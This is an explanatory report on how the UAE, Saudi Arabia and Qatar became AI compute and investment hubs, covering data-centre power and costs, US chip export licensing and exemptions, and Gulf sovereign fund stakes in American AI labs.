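# The Gulf states as AI compute and capital hubs, and why earlier AI scenarios left them out

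## What happened in the Gulf, and what AI scenarios are for

The Gulf states are six Arab monarchies on and near the Persian Gulf (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) that grew rich from oil and gas. Between 2023 and 2025, the UAE and Saudi Arabia became large buyers of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), hosts of some of the largest data-centre projects planned outside the United States, and major investors in American AI companies. In the same years, researchers published scenarios describing how very capable AI systems might arrive and what governments and companies would then do. The Gulf states played a role in few of the well-known ones.

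In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026), Justin Alexander, a fellow at Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a common narrative in which the United States and China are in a critical race, much like the Cold War space race. He objects that other countries are competing too. The institute published his text as a working paper without editorial review. The two-power framing presents AI as a contest between two countries, with everyone else as background.

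### Compute and what it takes

Compute means computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers from large amounts of data. Inference is producing an answer each time someone uses the finished model. Both run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for handling images. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, calls compute scarce and hierarchical. Training the best models takes the most advanced chips, packed into very large data centres with steady power, and only a handful of firms and countries can assemble all of these. Nvidia, an American company, has close to a monopoly on the chips. Its chips differ greatly in speed from one generation to the next, so analysts often count in H100-equivalents,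 the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance.

Engineers size a data centre by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A 1 GW site running at full power for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (1 GW for 8,760 hours). The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an analysis by the outside adviser Andrea Zanon, puts the whole UAE's consumption in 2025 at about 173 terawatt-hours. One such site would therefore add about 5% to national demand. Single campuses are approaching that size. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* compares an 800 MW site in Inner Mongolia, due for completion by the end of 2027, with one of about 820 MW in Abilene, Texas. Both figures count only the power for the computing equipment. Cooling needs additional power, and more of it in a hot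 climate. Alexander gives an average ratio of total power to computing power of about 1.8 in the Gulf, against 1.54 worldwide.

Power on this scale is hard to get quickly. According to The National, projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the American grid, and Tom's Hardware mentions turbine shortages that have pushed delivery estimates to 2030. Land matters too, because large training runs work best when the chips sit close together, which favours one big site over many small ones. Local opposition is another obstacle. Alexander cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, of dozens of American projects blocked or delayed, together worth tens of billions of dollars.

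Alexander estimates that 1 GW of capacity costs $10–20 billion or more. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion, so the cost can go well above $20 billion. In early 2026 Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, more than four times their total for 2023. These four are hyperscalers, companies that run fleets of very large data centres, and even they borrow heavily. A country that can offer cheap power, a free site and long-term capital therefore has something to sell them.

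### What the Gulf has to offer, and what it lacks

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have electricity, land and money but lack chips and trained people. Domestic gas fuels most of their power stations at low cost, and in October 2025 a Saudi solar project came in at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, by Alexander's account the second-lowest price ever for a solar plant. State-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, and Zanon thinks competitors will find that harder to copy than the energy itself. The money is in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds built up over decades from surplus oil and gas revenue. Alexander cites estimates that the Gulf's funds together hold over $5 trillion. Neither country makes advanced AI chips, and EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that those in the Gulf's data centres are American,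 as is much of the software that runs on them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have not yet trained many AI specialists themselves, but Alexander counts talent among the Gulf's strengths because they attract foreign specialists easily. However, one index he cites credits the two countries with only 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, and ranks them highest for the share of migrants within it.

The shortage of chips matters most, because Washington controls the supply. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, can currently buy controlled chips without an export licence, which is the US Commerce Department's permission to ship them to a given buyer or country. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that this will end in April 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or secures renewed approval.

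American firms will also use much of the computing capacity the Gulf builds. The largest Emirati project reserves its computing resources for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's official announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hosted compute is capacity located in one country that firms from another own, operate or mainly use. A data centre's location is therefore a poor guide to who controls it.

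Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, created G42. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42 set up MGX, a state-backed AI investment fund. In Saudi Arabia, the Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns Humain, the kingdom's AI company. The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned 5 GW development in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners.

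In the table below, the dates for most of the Gulf's own plans and companies come from Alexander and Soliman. UA.News, a minor outlet, covers the newest deal in *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The UAE launches a national AI strategy and appoints a minister for AI |
| 2018 | Sheikh Tahnoon founds G42 |
| 2019 | Saudi Arabia sets up a state authority for data and AI |
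| 2023 | Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute releases the first Falcon language models |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its chip licensing rules to the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| March 2024 | Abu Dhabi launches MGX |
| April 2024 | Microsoft buys a stake in G42 |
| 12 May 2025 | Saudi Arabia launches Humain |
| 15 May 2025 | The UAE and the United States unveil the 5 GW campus |
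| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran, and war begins |
| March 2026 | Iranian attacks damage Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain |
| July 2026 | A US rule frees G42 from individual chip licences |
| September 2026 | Reuters reports that the UAE is revising the campus plan |
| 2 November 2026 | G42, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi state oil company ADNOC announce a partnership |
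| November 2026 | Iran resumes attacks on US military targets in Bahrain |

The entry on the revised campus plan is the least certain. Six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them said that a network of sites across the country would now probably replace the single campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. The war has not ended either. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes an April ceasefire and a June memorandum that soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf. WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026) reports that the November attacks ended a lull of roughly two months. At the start of December, Qatar was still trying to restart talks.

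### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one way the future could go. Its writer picks a starting point, usually the present, and works out step by step what the main actors would do next. People write scenarios to find consequences that are hard to see by studying one trend at a time, such as what a government would do on learning that a rival's laboratory is six months ahead. A scenario can be useful even if its writer thinks another future is more likely.

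A forecast is a claim, with a probability or a number, that someone can later score against what happened. Alexander quotes one from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, that American AI compute would grow from around 15 GW at the start of 2026 to 50 GW by 2028. If the figure in 2028 is 20 GW, the forecast was wrong, however good the reasoning behind it.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The scenario may still be more likely than any other story told in equal detail. A reader who marks it wrong because events went differently is treating it as a forecast, which it isn't. But many scenarios contain forecasts, such as a date or a quantity that the writer does expect, and a reader can fairly check those one at a time.

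Every scenario leaves out nearly everything, so a reasonable test of an omission is to put the missing thing back and see whether it changes what the main actors can do or how the story ends. Kuwait had no national AI strategy until 2024 and has lagged behind its neighbours, and a story about the first AI systems to outperform human researchers probably loses nothing by skipping it. The UAE is a harder case, because the answer depends largely on the size of the Gulf's build-out. If American companies come to keep a large share of their compute in the UAE, a story that relies on American control of compute is incomplete without the country, where that compute would be within range of Iranian missiles. If the share stays tiny, the writer can skip the UAE too.

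A writer can also openly set a region aside to keep the story short, and readers then know not to draw conclusions about it. Leaving it out without saying so is worse, because readers can't tell whether the writer judged the region unimportant or never thought of it.

### Failing to foresee and failing to include

Critics can make two similar-sounding complaints about a scenario. One is that it failed to foresee a development that there was little public sign of when the scenario was written. The other is that it left out a development that was already public.

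The two sources for most of the background above show the difference between failing to foresee an event and failing to include it, though neither is a scenario. Soliman's primer, published on 26 February 2026, argued that Gulf compute, spread over many sites, would recover from attack more easily than oil installations, and that the United States could benefit from it without having to defend it as it once defended energy infrastructure. War began two days later, and in March Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centres. Soliman did not foresee the war, but this was a mild failure because the primer did warn that an enemy could target data centres. Alexander had also finished an optimistic draft in late February, but he added a section on the war before the paper appeared in April. If he had published the draft unchanged in April, leaving out the war would have been a failure to include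 it.

The first charge is often weak. Few people can predict next year's events, and a writer who missed one may have reasoned well from the evidence at the time. The second charge needs an answer, because the information was available and the writer left it out. There may be a good reason, such as a judgement that the development was too small to matter.

Which criticism fits a scenario depends on how specifically the critic describes what it left out. Hardly anyone outside the negotiations could have included a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi before May 2025, but the UAE's AI minister, state-backed AI company and AI investment fund were public knowledge well before then. A critic who says only that a scenario "missed the Gulf" treats these omissions as the same. A fair criticism has to name a particular development, the date it became public and the date the writer stopped writing, which can be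 months before publication.

Why did well-known scenarios of advanced AI leave out the Gulf? Which of them failed to foresee its role, and which foresaw it but failed to include it? Given how much of the Gulf's announced compute has been built, would including the region change any of their conclusions?

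## How US chip licences became a bargain with the Gulf

American officials first used their control over chip exports to keep advanced chips away from China. By 2026 they were also using it to win investment and security promises from Gulf governments, and to reward the UAE for its help in the war with Iran.

### How a licence works

The exporter, not the buyer, needs the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS gives every controlled product a classification number and sorts countries into lettered groups. The most capable AI chips are classified as 3A090, and the servers that contain them as 4A090. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the people who will use it.

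Suppose a Saudi company wants to buy Nvidia servers. The exporter applies to BIS and names the ultimate consignee (the party that will receive the goods abroad) and every end user. Officials then judge the risk that the chips will end up with someone BIS did not approve, known as diversion, and whether the sale suits American foreign policy. They can approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it, and without approval the exporter can't lawfully ship. Taking months to answer also puts pressure on the buyer, who has a building and no chips to put in it.

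A buyer who is refused a licence has few ways round the decision. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the American rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that BIS still applies this extension of the rules to every destination. EnterpriseAM reports that chips from Nvidia's competitors AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals.

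After a sale, several parties help check that the rules are followed. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026), a July 2026 rule, mentions an American export control officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Exporters file their shipments electronically and keep records for five years. Buyers may also have to accept security and reporting duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a company that breaks the rules on the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts it off from American suppliers unless they obtain a special licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November 2026, also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export-control status.

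### From a China rule to a Gulf rule

US chip controls reached the Gulf as a by-product of American policy on China. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. On 17 October 2023 it tightened the limits because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below them. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* explains that BIS also extended the controls beyond China and Macau to countries where it saw a national security or diversion risk. The new licence requirement applied to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It covered the UAE because BIS had put the country in D:4, a group for countries that raise missile-technology concerns. WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the result as a ban on major chip sales to the Gulf, imposed for fear that the chips would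 reach China and lasting until 2025.

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let officials vet a foreign data centre in advance, after which exporters could send it controlled equipment without a separate application for each shipment. The 2026 rule for the UAE similarly has BIS approve the recipient rather than each delivery.

The Microsoft deal showed what a Gulf company might give up to earn that kind of trust. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding security assurance agreement, which they had worked out with both governments. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing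 out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. G42 made its main concession on China more than a year before the campus agreement, while the Biden administration was still in office.

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

BIS published a far broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes, sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Biden administration wanted to limit adversaries' access to the inputs for advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

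The UAE and Saudi Arabia fell into the middle tier. Each country in that tier could generally import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s up to the end of 2027, though companies with special approval could bring in more. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts each, servers included, 50,000 H100s draw about 65 MW, less than a tenth of the capacity of the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies were due to comply. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the announcement was only a press release. The rule had not been repealed, and companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether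 the press release legally counted as a rule. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, and wrote then that it had never enforced it.

Gulf buyers still needed licences after May 2025. BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement but kept requiring licences for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, including the UAE, which was in D:4. However, the change removed a published formula for how many chips a country could have, so each Gulf government had to negotiate its own number with American officials, who could ask for something in return.

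### What the UAE promised

Two days after BIS dropped the rule, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed al-Nahyan, unveiled the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, along with a new agreement between their governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement describes the UAE's obligations in general terms. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks, in which a data centre's operator verifies who is using its computers. The campus would give American cloud companies a base within 3,200 km of nearly half the world's population.

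In its July 2026 press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitments under the 2025 framework, including "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The bureau gave no sum or deadline and didn't explain whether matching means dollar for dollar or megawatt for megawatt. Peng Xiao made the same promise for his company, G42, also without a figure, in a statement published in AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

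Reuters described the exchange more bluntly in September 2026. In its report, carried by The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for access to Nvidia chips and other advanced technology. Reuters cites no source for this account. The six unnamed people in the article were discussing the redesign of the campus, so they didn't necessarily confirm it.

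The part about investment fits the official promise of matching investment. The part about China has no equivalent in the terms the two governments announced in May 2025 or in the July 2026 rule, but it's plausible because G42 had already turned away from Chinese hardware. No published text specifies whether "AI ties" means only equipment or also includes Chinese investors, researchers and freely downloadable Chinese models.

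### From 35,000 chips to 300,000

The first big approvals for Gulf companies came six months after the campus announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* (November 2025) announced that the department had authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, was then the company's most advanced product. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 says it will run the chips under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which the Commerce Department approved. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers, 35,000 chips need around 70 MW. That is 1.4% of the campus's planned 5 GW, so the approval covered only the project's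 opening stage.

The July 2026 rule went much further. BIS took the UAE out of D:4 and D:3, a similar group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and moved it to A:5, which includes Washington's closest export-control partners. Officials gave mostly military reasons, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026) also connects the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran.

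The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted particular recipients. Some newspapers had wrongly reported that advanced chips were now licence-free for the UAE. The exempt recipients are the UAE government's own agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The government exemption covers the ministry of defence but not state-owned corporations. The recipients' entries on the exemption list set no limit on quantity.

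Any other company can ask to join the list. After consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, based on American security interests and the applicant's record of compliance. The American companies' exemption is wider than G42's and covers items such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 to avoid applying again, but BIS doesn't define the term. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition. The companies might meet it by registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate board with American control. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about a majority sale. June Park,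 a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring. In 2024 American officials wanted G42 to change its suppliers in return for chips. By 2026 they were seeking considerably more, at least hinting that it should become an American company.

In November 2026 BIS turned to remote access, in which a customer rents a chip's computing power over a network. An exporter now needs a licence for any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

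Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites working together as one system count together towards the limit, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing its chips among several buildings. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew the chips would serve a restricted customer. BIS kept the UAE's licence requirement and its list of exempt recipients, but abolished the 2024 scheme for vetted data centres.

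A week after filing that rule, Washington announced its largest approval for a Gulf state. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", now the Trump administration's official term for AI. According to the Wall Street Journal, the deal covers 300,000 chips, more than eight times what G42 or Humain got in 2025. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company.

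The table shows how the main Gulf buyers stood in early December 2026.

| Buyer | Position |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Exempt from chip licences |
| G42 and Core42 | Exempt until 6 April 2027, then only with fresh approval or as US companies |
| Eight named American companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE | Exempt, with no expiry date |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
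| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Approval from November 2025 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Qatar | Approval for 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned sites |

### Alignment, diversion and American capacity

Supporters of the deals argue that American chips bind the Gulf to the United States. The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the 2025 approvals as a core part of "Compute Diplomacy" and a regulatory precedent for dealing with other countries on AI. The argument depends on switching being expensive. A company that has filled its data centres with Nvidia chips and runs Microsoft or Oracle software on them would pay heavily to move to Chinese equipment, and it needs new American chips every few years to keep up. The best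 evidence for this view is that G42 gave up Chinese hardware in the hope of getting American technology.

A sceptic can answer that chips already delivered keep working after a quarrel, so each delivery uses up some of Washington's leverage. How much is left depends on how fast old chips become obsolete and whether Chinese manufacturers catch up with Nvidia. Even Soliman, who supports the deals, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by building into America's compute network.

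Those who fear diversion can point to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Investigators spent more than two years examining whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and in November 2026 the Trump administration put it on the Entity List. The case that Megaspeed diverted chips is strong, though the allegations remain unproven. In March American prosecutors also charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer in a smuggling case.

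Neither case involves the Gulf. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a news digest, notes that companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence for more than two years, so Megaspeed's purchases didn't go through the vetting that G42 and Humain faced. Defenders of the Gulf deals can fairly say that diversion happened where Washington had stopped checking. The Megaspeed case still counts against exemptions like the one BIS gave G42 in July, which remove the review of individual sales.

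Chinese companies could get access to chips by renting them in Abu Dhabi as well as by smuggling them. American rules hardly covered such rentals until November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. The know-your-customer promise in the 2025 partnership was therefore the more important safeguard for the campus. It may become so again, because WilmerHale's lawyers question whether BIS has the authority for its new rule. BIS had lobbied Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

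Washington's approval of chip sales to China weakens the diversion argument further. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports licensing records that a House committee released in November. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Approvals for G42 and Humain totalled 70,000, or 8% of that. The Chinese total included Nvidia's H200, which is less capable than the GB300, and the records don't show how many chips the companies received. Still, officials who feared Chinese access above all would have had more reason to worry about the licences for Chinese firms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, doubts that the department did any serious security review before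 granting them.

Warren questioned the motive for the July rule and wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a digital token from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. The payment doesn't prove that anyone wrote the rule to please MGX, but outsiders have no good way to rule that out because a few officials decide these cases one by one and publish little of their reasoning.

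The remaining objection is that sending chips to the Gulf leaves fewer for American sites. The Diffusion Rule would have dealt with this through limits, whereas the Trump administration relies on the UAE's promise to match what it builds at home with data centres in the United States. So far the visible matching is small. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, a total of 80 MW against Stargate UAE's 1 GW. Emirati investment in other companies' American data centres may also count, but without a published definition nobody outside the two governments can work out the total.

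Defenders have a better reply, which is that many of the chips are meant for American users. American-owned sites are to receive up to two thirds of Qatar's 300,000. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the 84 MW in Saudi Arabia is for an unnamed American customer. Because of the queues for grid connections in the United States, some of this capacity might not have come online any sooner there.

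Trump seems undecided. HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*, a copy of a newspaper column, reports that in November he threatened to ban American technology companies from building data centres abroad. Such a ban would stop much of the Gulf's build-out even if every chip licence stayed in force.

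## How Gulf state money entered American AI

The Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, a year before the US government approved G42's first big chip order. By the end of 2026, MGX had backed three competing American AI laboratories, and state investors from Qatar and Saudi Arabia had invested in some of the same companies. The UAE later promised further investment as part of its chip deal, but Gulf governments also wanted high returns and income that depends less on oil.

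A sovereign wealth fund can buy shares in an AI lab, buy a company that owns data centres, join a project with other backers, or set up an AI company at home. The fund can decide what its own company builds, whereas shares in a lab give it a claim on profits and perhaps a vote.

Abu Dhabi does most of its AI investing through MGX. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea to 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. MGX also invests outside money. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that it beat its $45 billion target with money from institutions and private investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. Semafor also lists regional sovereign funds among the contributors. Some of the money MGX puts into OpenAI may therefore come from European institutions, although Sheikh Tahnoon chairs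 the firm.

### Shares in the laboratories

TRENDS MENA reports that MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024, which valued the company at $157 billion. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI* reports that MGX joined a separate $6.6 billion deal a year later, at a valuation of about $500 billion. In the 2024 round, OpenAI issued new shares and received the money. The 2025 deal was a secondary sale, in which existing shareholders sell their shares and keep the proceeds, so OpenAI received no money from it to spend on chips.

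In March 2026, MGX joined its largest OpenAI funding round by total size. Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026), a text from the UAE's state news agency, describes MGX as a co-lead of the $122 billion round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each, which left about $12 billion for MGX and all other investors combined.

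MGX's investment was part of that remainder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) lists MGX as one of five firms leading a portion of about $10 billion, which at least three more investors planned to join. If the five had split the whole portion equally, MGX would have paid $2 billion, which is 1.6% of the round and less than 0.25% of OpenAI's new valuation. MGX may have paid more than an equal share, and it already held stock from earlier rounds, but "co-lead" makes its part sound much bigger than it was.

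Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a better-documented case because it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX already had a stake when it co-led a $30 billion funding round in February, at a valuation of $380 billion. MGX then joined a $65 billion round in May, at $965 billion, and bought more shares in the initial public offering. An MGX spokesperson put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the first day's closing price.

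MGX probably owned between 1% and 5% of Anthropic. The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026) reports an IPO price of $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and a close of $97.17, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion. MGX's $20 billion gain alone equals 1.1% of the closing value. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the prospectus generally doesn't name holders below 5% and that Amazon and Alphabet are the only large shareholders it discloses, which suggests that MGX held less than 5%.

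The amount MGX paid is harder to estimate, but Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, offers a comparison. Chong reports in *'IPO and beyond'* that GIC put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds and that its stake was worth about $15 billion at the IPO price. At the closing price, GIC had gained nearly $3 for every dollar invested. At that rate of return, MGX would have needed to invest about $7 billion to gain $20 billion. It could have invested much more or much less, because a dollar invested in February bought about two and a half times as much of Anthropic as a dollar invested in May.

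Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), invested in Anthropic in the same way. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) reports that QIA joined more than a dozen other firms in the September 2025 round, which valued Anthropic at $183 billion. A person familiar with the deal said that QIA sees language models as infrastructure, like mobile networks. The report doesn't include the size of QIA's investment.

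The third laboratory is Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. MGX joined xAI's $20 billion funding round in January 2026. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) also lists QIA and Humain as xAI backers. Saudi Arabia's PIF owns Humain, so it has an indirect interest in xAI.

Some Emirati money in these companies is private. Damac, a Dubai property developer, invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, and its founder, Hussain Sajwani, says the three investments earn Damac a few billion dollars a month. Adding Damac's holdings to MGX's would overstate what Abu Dhabi's government controls.

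### Data-centre companies and joint projects

A fund that buys a data-centre company gets its buildings, power connections and rental income. In October 2025 MGX joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group that includes the American asset manager BlackRock, to buy Aligned Data Centers. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) puts the price at an estimated $40 billion. Varghese reports that the buyers have completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the company.

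The $40 billion paid for Aligned went mainly to its previous owners, and only the $5 billion is clearly meant for new capacity. That smaller figure is therefore the better starting point for measuring how much Gulf money adds to American compute. Only MGX's part of it counts, and its partners haven't published that amount separately. Buying Aligned gives MGX more control than a small shareholding in an AI lab would, because a company's owners choose its managers and approve its expansion, but MGX has to agree those decisions with its partners.

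UA.News lists MGX as an initial investor in Stargate, a joint American project, along with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, but doesn't give the size of its investment or its percentage stake. Its status as an initial investor doesn't show how much it has paid or what it could do if the others changed the plan.

A French project shows what privileges a partner may negotiate. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI laboratory Mistral plan to build up to 3 GW of computing capacity through a venture called Campus AI. Mistral, which needs the capacity, gets priority access to the computers, the only known privilege in the deal. MGX's return will depend on how much customers pay to use them.

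### Pledges, commitments and payments

Press reports often list pledges, signed commitments and payments side by side, though they are very different. A pledge states an intention and cannot be enforced. A signed commitment binds the parties, though often only if certain conditions are met or up to a maximum amount. A payment is money already transferred. QIA's plan to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years is a pledge, and it covers every industry. The sum nearly equals the fund's current assets, so QIA would have to rely heavily on future income or sell much of what it owns elsewhere.

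Investors have signed commitments of $49 billion to MGX's fund, but they usually send money to this kind of fund in stages, as the manager finds something to buy, so much of it may still be unspent. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* reports that the fund has invested in 14 companies, including OpenAI, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, TikTok and Khazna, an Emirati data-centre operator. The $49 billion should not all be counted as Gulf money for American AI, because some of it comes from outside the Gulf and some goes to investments outside American AI.

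Investors outside the Gulf also attach conditions to their money. For example, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

| Deal | Headline sum | Stage in late 2026 | Gulf state investor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIA in the United States | $500 billion over ten years | Pledge | All of it, across all industries |
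| MGX's first fund | $49 billion | Signed commitments, partly invested | Shared with outside investors |
| Aligned Data Centers | About $40 billion | Purchase completed | MGX's share not disclosed |
| OpenAI's March 2026 round | $122 billion | Completed, $35 billion of it conditional | MGX within a slice of about $10 billion |
| Anthropic's February 2026 round | $30 billion | Completed | MGX's share not disclosed |
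| Aramco's stake in Humain | $2.6 billion | Completed, with cash due during 2026 | All of it |
| National Infrastructure Fund loans to Humain | Up to $667 million | Signed | All of it |

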